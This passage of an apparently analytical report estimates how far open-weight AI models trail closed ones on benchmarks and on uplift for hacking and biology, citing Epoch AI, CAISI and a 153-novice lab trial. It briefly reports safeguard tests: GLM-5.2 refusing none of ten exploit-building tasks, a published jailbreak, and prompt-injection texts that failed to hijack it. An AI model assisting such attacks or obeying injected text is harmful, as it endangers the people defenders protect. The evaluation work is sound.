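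Eighty-three days is long compared with the gaps that people quote. It is most of the 93 days that Raschka measured for one open model, and over a third of Barry's six to seven months for hacking. One embarrassing accident is a poor guide to how fast companies announce new abilities, since they have commercial reasons to announce those. It is better evidence of how fast they disclose bad news from their own logs.

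### Who has to be told

Laws now require some notice, but an injury or a model's size usually triggers it, and it usually goes to a government office.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The Commission can therefore learn that a large model is coming before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities, but it learns nothing more from the notice. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents, which the act defines by harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic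 risk, so the largest open-weight models are covered.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with no exception for open weights. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers catastrophic harm, bodily injury after theft of the weights or loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. These summaries are more useful for early warning because they cover the period before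 release, but they inform a state office, not the hospital or software company that would need to act.

The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but does not yet cover open ones. If a closed model has the ability first, reviewing it can still warn defenders about the open model that will follow. But the framework gives no notice when an open developer adds an ability the reviewers have not seen.

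CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue, and that the Australian government had accepted every recommendation of its review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting requirements, without setting a rule or start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Until it passes, an Australian agency in Services Australia's position still depends on the developer choosing to notify it and on staff reading the message.

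## Reading benchmark estimates of the gap between open and closed models

Few defenders get private briefings on new capabilities, so many plan around published estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. In 2026, one estimate put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, and another put it about 8 months behind. The estimates used different tests and different ways of counting the months.

Benchmark comparisons estimate the *parity lag*, which is how long it takes an open-weight model to match an earlier closed model's benchmark score. This is the easiest lag to measure because testers can give both models the same questions.

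### Counting back from an open model's release

Suppose an open-weight model with score $s$ comes out on date $d$, and $T(s)$ is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least $s$. The parity lag at release is

$$L = d - T(s).$$

Raschka applied this rule to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi is the gap on 3 December, 29 days after the weights came out, when no open model had yet scored higher.

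The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If a model stays the best open model for $k$ days, the average gap over that time is $L + k/2$. Over Kimi's first 29 days, the average was about 78 days. Estimates that use only release days are shorter than averages over all days.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) applied the same rule to Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index. Of 324 open models, 23 were the best open model yet when they came out. The gap was widest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and narrowest for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, at 2.2 months. GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, was 3.4 months behind.

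Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions are mostly English text, so a school worried about fake nude pictures would learn almost nothing from the index.

### Epoch AI's matching on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it plotted one line for the best score any model had reached by each date and another for the best open-weight score. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given score is the number of months open models took to catch up. Averaged over all the scores both lines had reached since January 2023, this distance was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI's headline gave as around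 three. The vertical distance, the difference in score on a given day, averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

The average covers gaps of very different lengths. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and Epoch AI counted the two as level, at 125 points to 126, because the difference was within the noise. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

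In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a different calculation:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since that date.
4. Average the counts over all the days.

To decide what "significantly better" means, Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times, with replacement, and recalculates every ECI each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average gap was four months, or 8 points. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the gap would have been six months.

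The estimated lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on the matching rule. The model came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under the strict rule, it was at least five months behind on its release day. But the scores are uncertain by several points. If the lenient rule counts Kimi K2.6 as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, released in December, the gap is measured from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and is two and a half months.

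Epoch AI called the four-month gap slightly larger than the earlier one. The difference is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the first calculation averaged over scores while the second averaged over days. Gaps in points are also hard to compare. In October 2025 Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but after it added more data, those two models were less than 3 points apart.

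Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap of 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so converting points into time this way gives a lag twice as long as the headline figure.

### Timing when models first cross each score

A third method measures the gap on one benchmark at a time. The analyst sets score thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek R1 was the first open model to pass several of the same thresholds, on 20 January 2025, so the gap at each of those is 4.3 months.

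A 2026 analysis did this for 17 benchmarks and collected about 110 crossings. Nine of the benchmarks were public, meaning anyone can read the questions, and eight were private. The best open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and had grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so the trend is more likely to be real.

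The method needs several judgements. If a benchmark's owners never tested an important model, that model might have crossed a mark before the first one on record. The analysts dropped crossings where this seemed likely to change the gap much. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of these decisions, and the analysts overruled some. The analysts also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, so that one good release could not produce many data points.

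The average includes only gaps that open models have already closed. If a closed model passed a given score in March and no open model has passed it by December, that gap is left out, however long it has lasted. The average therefore measures how long the gaps that open models recently closed had lasted, and does not forecast how long the remaining gaps will last.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also measured how long open models took to catch up with OpenAI's o1 models from September 2024, but got 8.5 months. They think every benchmark belongs to a period, because developers work on it until everyone scores well and then lose interest. They therefore chose a different set of tests for each period, scaled each test so that the period's best model got 100, and took a plain average of the scores. On that average, the original DeepSeek R1 was still 12.1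 points short, and only its updated version of May 2025 closed the gap. Both results can be right, because the original R1 had already matched o1-preview on some scores in January.

### CAISI's single scale and its assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing centre for AI. It puts models on a common scale with *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams in which some questions are harder than others. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

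$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail, and models can be compared even if they did not all take the same tests. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% success rate.

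For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, the overall scale drew on 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and the testers fitted a separate scale for hacking. They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. (For hacking alone, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and Barry put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven.)

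One number for overall ability can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. The formula gives each model a single $\theta$, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long programming tasks gets a value in between. GLM-5.2's two lags show that the choice of tasks alone can change the estimated lag by two months.

CAISI set up the evaluation carefully. It downloaded the Z.ai model's weights and ran them on its own servers, in a slightly compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. For the ability tests, it used versions of the leading American models with the outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would lower their scores less.

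The testers also checked GLM-5.2's safeguards. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even when the testers added a published jailbreak, but it refused none of ten long tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models. None of 31 public attack texts hijacked it through the emails and documents it was reading. The tests covered only misuse through text inputs, and the testers did not try altering the downloaded weights to remove refusals.

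Z.ai had made a bolder claim about coding, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, so the claim implies a lag of two months or less. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished programming test, so the lag on that test was more than four months.

CAISI (2026) had assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier and put it about 8 months behind the frontier, while yaroslavvb's match on the Intelligence Index gives a lag of 2.2 months.

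| Open-weight model | Who estimated the lag | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | its own coding results | 2 months or less |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | scale fitted to 15 benchmarks | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cloutier and colleagues | four tests of AI agents | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
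| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | CAISI's own evaluations | about 8 months |

### How saturated tests hide the gap

A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. A stronger model then cannot score much higher, and a weaker one looks as if it has caught up. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, show this effect.

| Test | What it asks | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
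|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as a model Anthropic thought too dangerous to release. But it beat that model on the mathematics test and trailed it on GPQA Diamond by only 1.5 points, less than the margin of error. Someone who looked only at those two tests would conclude that an open model had caught up.

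The odds show the difference more clearly than the percentages do. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 gets about 10.6 answers right for each one wrong, and Mythos Preview gets 13.1. On CAISI's scale that ratio is worth

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{13.1}{10.6} \approx 36 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation for PortBench gives odds of 0.72 and 4.0, and a difference of about 300 points. This difference is rough because PortBench counts how many hidden checks a rewritten program passes, and these checks are not separate tasks.

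The two tests differ in more than saturation. PortBench is also unpublished, so developers could not train on it, and it consists of long programming tasks, at which the leading American models are particularly strong. SWE-bench Verified is public and less saturated, and the gap there was 14 points. The gap on PortBench therefore probably reflects both the trailing models' real weakness at long tasks and their developers' inability to train on the test.

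These differences are in scores, not months. To turn PortBench's 41.7 into a lag, an analyst has to find out when a closed model first reached that score. A score difference can also be large when the lag is short, if frontier scores have just jumped.

### Which way the biases push

Training on public tests makes the gap look too short. Developers can tune a model to the kind of question a public benchmark asks, and questions can end up in the training data. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. The 17-benchmark analysis found a lag almost twice as long on private tests. Part of that difference may come from the type of test, since the reasoning tests were all private and showed the largest gap of any category. Some of the private tests also weren't fully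 private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could have raised its models' scores and made the gap look too long.

Estimates also understate the gap because they usually count from a closed model's release, which leaves out the time the finished model went unreleased. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, Anthropic released its first public model of that class 114 days later. This bias matters most to defenders who had a warning before the release.

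Developers' self-reported scores usually make their own models look better. Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2 made the gap look shorter, and a closed developer's claim would make it look longer. The 17-benchmark analysis relied partly on self-reported scores for 2023 and 2024. Honest scores also differ between testers. CAISI says its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions and a different budget.

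Poor hosting makes the gap look longer than it is. Many testers use a company that hosts an open model instead of running it themselves. In August 2025 Simon Willison published a comparison in which one open model got 93.3% on a test at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft's Azure, and 36.7% at a host that sells heavily compressed models. A year later Artificial Analysis (2026) started an index of how much accuracy each host preserves, measured against its own copy of the model. Artificial Analysis says that hosts compress weights and rewrite software to save money and time, and that they sometimes ship bugs. The problem is worst for private tests, because their owners often avoid the developer's own service to keep the questions secret. An attacker who runs the weights properly gets the full model, so a degraded score can make defenders think they have more time than they do.

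*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its best performance, and it can make the measured gap larger or smaller. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a particular instruction from Z.ai about how to format answers, so a tester who didn't know about the instruction would have made the open model look weaker. The gap looks smaller if the closed model refuses tasks or has a tight budget, or if the open model has a generous one. A generous budget was one of the complaints about Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026.

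According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and guessed six, noting that its scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens (units of text) than its rivals do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking. Cloutier and colleagues found that it might score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

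The measured gap also depends on which closed model the open models are compared with. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days apart in late 2025. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but no open model overtook GPT-5.2 until GLM-5.2, after six months. GPT-5.2 had scored higher, but most experts treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the period because it worked more reliably. Either choice is defensible, so an analyst who wants a short gap can pick the lower-scoring model.

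Public tests, unreleased models and the lenient matching rule all shorten Epoch AI's four-month estimate, and Epoch AI itself expects it to understate the true gap. For broad ability in the first half of 2026, a gap of six to eight months fits CAISI's results, the private benchmarks and Epoch AI's strict rule better than one of four months. The main reason for caution is that poor hosting may have inflated the gap measured on the private benchmarks. Defenders who are planning protection should still allow for the short end of the range, because preparing too early does them less harm than preparing too late.

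### Estimates from the last months of 2026

Later estimates varied just as widely. In September Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of about seven months on a new test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture, where the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models that same month, and that by November tighter chip rules and measures against copying from closed models had raised the possibility of a nine-month lag. Raschka's other figure for 3 December is 177 days, for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

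The measured gap can also change when an index's publisher changes its tests. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, after a change to the tests that set Chinese models back slightly. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time, and the same two models scored 368 and 337 on it.

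Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) shows the risk of relying on one index. In June the company extended the trend in a single index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December, but Raschka's count on that day was 93. When Doubleword repeated the analysis on 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months.

### A checklist for a published figure

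1. **Find the original measurement.** FutureSearch's *open weight llm overtaking closed weight* repeats both Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight. The same number on three websites may come from one test.
2. **Check which groups it compares.** Chinese against American models is a different comparison from open against closed, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.
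3. **See what starts and stops the clock.** The start may be the end of training, a private preview or a public release. The stop should be the day the weights came out. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July.
4. **Look for the matching rule.** If "caught up" means "not significantly worse", ask what the lag would be with a strict rule. For Epoch AI in 2026 that added two months.
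5. **Look at the scores themselves.** If both models get above 90%, the test cannot show who is ahead. Give more weight to tests that are hard and unpublished.
6. **Ask who ran the models, and how.** Prefer an independent tester who ran the weights on its own machines, gave both sides similar budgets and instructions, and stopped refusals from counting as failures.
7. **Read the interval and the date.** An average of 3.5 months with an interval from 1.1 to 5.3 does not justify a plan that works only if the gap is at least three months. A figure from the day of an open release was at its shortest that day.
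8. **Compare the tests with the harm.** Six months on science questions and programming is a reasonable first guess for an attack made of programming work. For fake images, or for someone working with live organisms, it may have no connection to the date that matters.

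## Measuring whether a model helps with the harmful task itself

To find $u_r$, the date when a route first offers the actor enough uplift, researchers have to compare people who use the model with people who do not. They cannot determine this date from a benchmark score.

For a group of similar people attempting the same task, let $s_0$ be the share who complete it with the tools they already had, and $s_M$ the share who complete it with model $M$. Researchers report uplift either as the ratio $s_M / s_0$ or as the difference $s_M - s_0$, and the two can give very different impressions. If a model raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the ratio is four and the difference is 0.3 percentage points. That increase hardly matters if ten people are likely to try, but it means 3,000 more successes if a million people try.

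### Choosing the baseline and the people

The result depends heavily on what counts as "the tools they already had". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that decisions about open releases should consider *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. They proposed six steps, which are listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst specifies the threat, estimates how large it is without open models, checks which defences exist, gathers evidence of what the release adds, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, and found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was.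 According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with a baseline.

In August 2025, OpenAI published a partial comparison of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, with other open models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers tried to get the best possible biology scores out of gpt-oss. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version, so they judged the marginal risk over existing open models to be minimal. They did not put the same effort into the other models and so probably understated what those models could do, which strengthens their conclusion.

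Comparing a new model with those already available helps a company decide whether to release it, but it cannot measure a lag. Suppose 10% of people can do a task with the internet alone, and each of eight successive open models raises the success rate to 1.1 times what it was before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after the eighth release 21% of people can do the task. To find out when a capability has spread, analysts have to keep the baseline fixed at what people had before the frontier model appeared.

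The choice of participants matters as much, because a trial with undergraduates cannot show how much the same model would help a trained technician. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on biology and suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A state laboratory may gain little relative to what it can already do, but a small improvement there could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for a person working alone. Chan and colleagues want researchers to report uplift separately for each group.

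### From written tests to people doing the task

The cheapest evidence comes from knowledge tests, in which models and experts answer the same written questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory work, Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. Both scores are better than they look, because a correct answer must pick out every true statement from a list and no false ones. With five statements, a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. On its own troubleshooting questions, AISI found that the best models score almost 90% higher than experts, who score 44%. A model first beat the experts on these questions in mid-2024.

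Models still outscore human experts on a newer test about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their possible use in weapons. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, every model compared scored between 48.3% and 61% on this test. The human reference score is 31%, which is above the median for expert biologists. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts answered only questions in their own fields while the models answered all 100, but it probably favours the experts.

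Only the tester uses the model in a knowledge test, so the test doesn't show whether a novice could use it. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice when an answer is wrong, and may be unable to carry out a correct instruction. Simulated tasks test some of this by giving people a realistic exercise on paper or on a computer, sometimes with a model and sometimes without. For hacking, the equivalent exercise is an attack on a simulated network. Controlled trials of the physical work come closest to the harm but cost the most.

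*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest public trial of the physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) is a study of novices working at computers. The table compares both with three earlier studies. The results for OpenAI and the research organisation RAND come from a summary by Chan and colleagues.

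| Who ran the study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, against the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 people | written questions about creating a biological threat | at most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND | people playing attackers | planning an attack on paper | no significant difference |
| AISI | non-experts | writing laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds of workable instructions (2.8 to 7.9) |
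| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | eight sets of biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |

The numbers in the last column measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. AISI's figure is an odds ratio, which sounds larger than the corresponding change in probability. If 20% of the internet group had written workable instructions, their odds of success would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

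The last two rows are the most interesting to compare because both groups of novices used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices working at computers did far better with AI than without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. In the laboratory, novices with AI were no more likely to finish than those without it. The participants also differed, and Zhang and colleagues had small groups of 10 and 47 people, some of whom had experience testing language models. But the physical work probably explains a large part of the difference in results.

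Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better on their own than novices did with them. The novices were ignoring or spoiling some of the models' help, so people who learn to use the models better could get more uplift even if the models don't improve.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

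Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks used non-pathogenic materials to imitate the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got safety training and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or more than doubling it.

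The trial was too small because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI did nothing, but much better evidence against the large effect that people expected. The panel's prediction was equivalent to about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were four.

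The other measurements slightly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, the easiest core task, which 68.8% completed with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

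After the trial had ended, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main result, but it deserves less weight because they did not plan it in advance.

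Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one core task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

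People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. AISI, however, reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies who used a model more were more likely to succeed at hard tasks, but it gives no figures. Neither result shows whether heavier use causes success, because someone whose experiment is going well may have more to ask about.

The trial could overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they tested each task separately, so participants faced fewer obstacles than a person working alone would. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

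According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, researchers overstate how much the need for practical know-how holds novices back, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through a complete procedure of this kind. But accurate guidance doesn't show that novices can follow it, and testing that would require another trial with novices.

### How small gains add up over several steps

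A 1.4-fold gain sounds modest, but a harm that needs several successes in a row can magnify it. Suppose a project has $n$ steps, a person completes each with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, so that success at one says nothing about success at the next. The person completes the whole project with probability $p^n$. If a model multiplies the chance at each step by $r$, the overall chance rises by a factor of

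$$\frac{(rp)^n}{p^n} = r^n.$$

If a task has five independent steps and people succeed at each one 50% of the time, about 3% of them complete the task. If a model raises the success rate at each step 1.4-fold, to 70%, then $0.7^5$, or 17%, complete it. That is about a five-fold gain, although 83% still fail.

This sum is a reason not to dismiss a small uplift per task, but it is a poor prediction for three reasons.

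The estimate of 1.42 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the lower end, each step would succeed 37% of the time and the whole project 0.7% of the time, so the model would make the novice much less likely to succeed. The upper end is impossible for a step that already succeeds half the time, because it would put the chance above 100%. These extremes somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty, because the range partly reflects differences between tasks, and five different steps are unlikely to all fall at the same end of it. Even so, the five-fold gain comes from raising an uncertain number to the fifth power, which magnifies any error in it.

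The steps are also probably not independent, because careful and patient people tend to do well at all of them. In the extreme case, everyone who passes the first step passes the other four. If half the group passes without AI and 70% passes with it, the overall gain is only 1.4-fold.

Hong and colleagues' data show how inaccurate it can be to assume that success at one task is independent of success at another. Working back from their published ratios, 14 of the 76 people without AI completed one of the harder core tasks and 9 completed the other. (Only people who had grown cells could attempt the second of these, so those 9 had completed two of the three tasks.) If success at the two harder tasks had been independent, about $76 \times \frac{14}{76} \times \frac{9}{76} = 1.7$ people would have completed all three, but five did. For the AI group, the same calculation gives 2.2, and four people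 completed all three. Part of the explanation is that Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

Finally, a model seldom helps equally at every step. In the trial, the AI group did slightly worse at one of the core tasks. Suppose AI raises the success rate of four steps from 50% to 70% but does nothing for a fifth, which succeeds 5% of the time. Overall success nearly quadruples, from 0.3% to 1.2%, but 95% of the people who reach the fifth step still fail there. To judge whether a new model matters for such a harm, testers should concentrate on the hardest step.

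### When an open model gives equal uplift

An open-weight model gives *equal uplift* when people succeed with it at least as often as they did with the frontier model, under the same conditions:

- The task is the same, with the same time limit and the same definition of success.
- The users are of the same kind. A specialist may get equal help from a model that a novice finds confusing.
- The baseline is the same, so that both models get credit for the same starting point.
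- Safeguards do not interfere with either model, because refusals would lower its success rate.

If $s_F$ is the success rate with the frontier model, $d_F$ the date on which that model first existed, and $d_O$ the first date on which some open model reaches $s_F$, the uplift lag is

$$d_O - d_F.$$

Safeguards still determine whether an actor can use the closed model in the meantime, which is a separate route with its own date.

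The studies in the table don't provide a value for $d_O$. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had access only to closed models, from three companies. Participants in the computer study could switch between several models, so their gain cannot be attributed to any one model. OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with the company's closed model o3. Even the version of gpt-oss they had tuned for biology beat o3 on only one test, by one point, and did worse on all the others. But these were knowledge tests without human users, so they cannot show how much less a novice would achieve with gpt-oss.

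Testing whether an open model gives the same uplift as closed models would need a much larger trial. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of telling a 5% completion rate from a 10% one requires about 430 people in each group. With groups the size of Hong and colleagues', an open model that led to two successes and one that led to eight would both not differ significantly from the closed models' four. Counting intermediate steps would help, because many more people complete those.

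Trials like this are also slow. Recruiting people, teaching them laboratory safety and giving them eight weeks to work takes months, and analysing the data takes more. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. By publication, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

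But an old trial of closed models can still be useful evidence about newer open ones. In April 2026, two months after Hong and colleagues' trial appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If equal scores meant equal help, the best open model that spring would have given a novice roughly the uplift found in the trial, with the same wide uncertainty. Defenders would then have had a trial result that applied to open models at about the time those models came out.

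Models with equal scores may not help equally with a harmful task, though. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in general reasoning. Anthropic tested it on sensitive biology and found that it had few if any guardrails but was not yet highly capable in that field. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it had some reason to stress the missing guardrails but less reason to play down the model's ability.

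Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, worried more about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that it would "significantly help" people with basic scientific training to make and use bioweapons. Adler argued that other developers would soon match it and that one of them might publish the weights. He acknowledged that Anthropic could be wrong about the danger, or that getting materials might be a bigger obstacle than people thought. Hong and colleagues' participants could use Opus 4 without its classifiers, and few finished the core tasks, which is some reassurance about complete novices in the laboratory. But Anthropic also tested whether people could write a detailed plan, and the studies of written and computer-based tasks suggest that AI helps much more with that.

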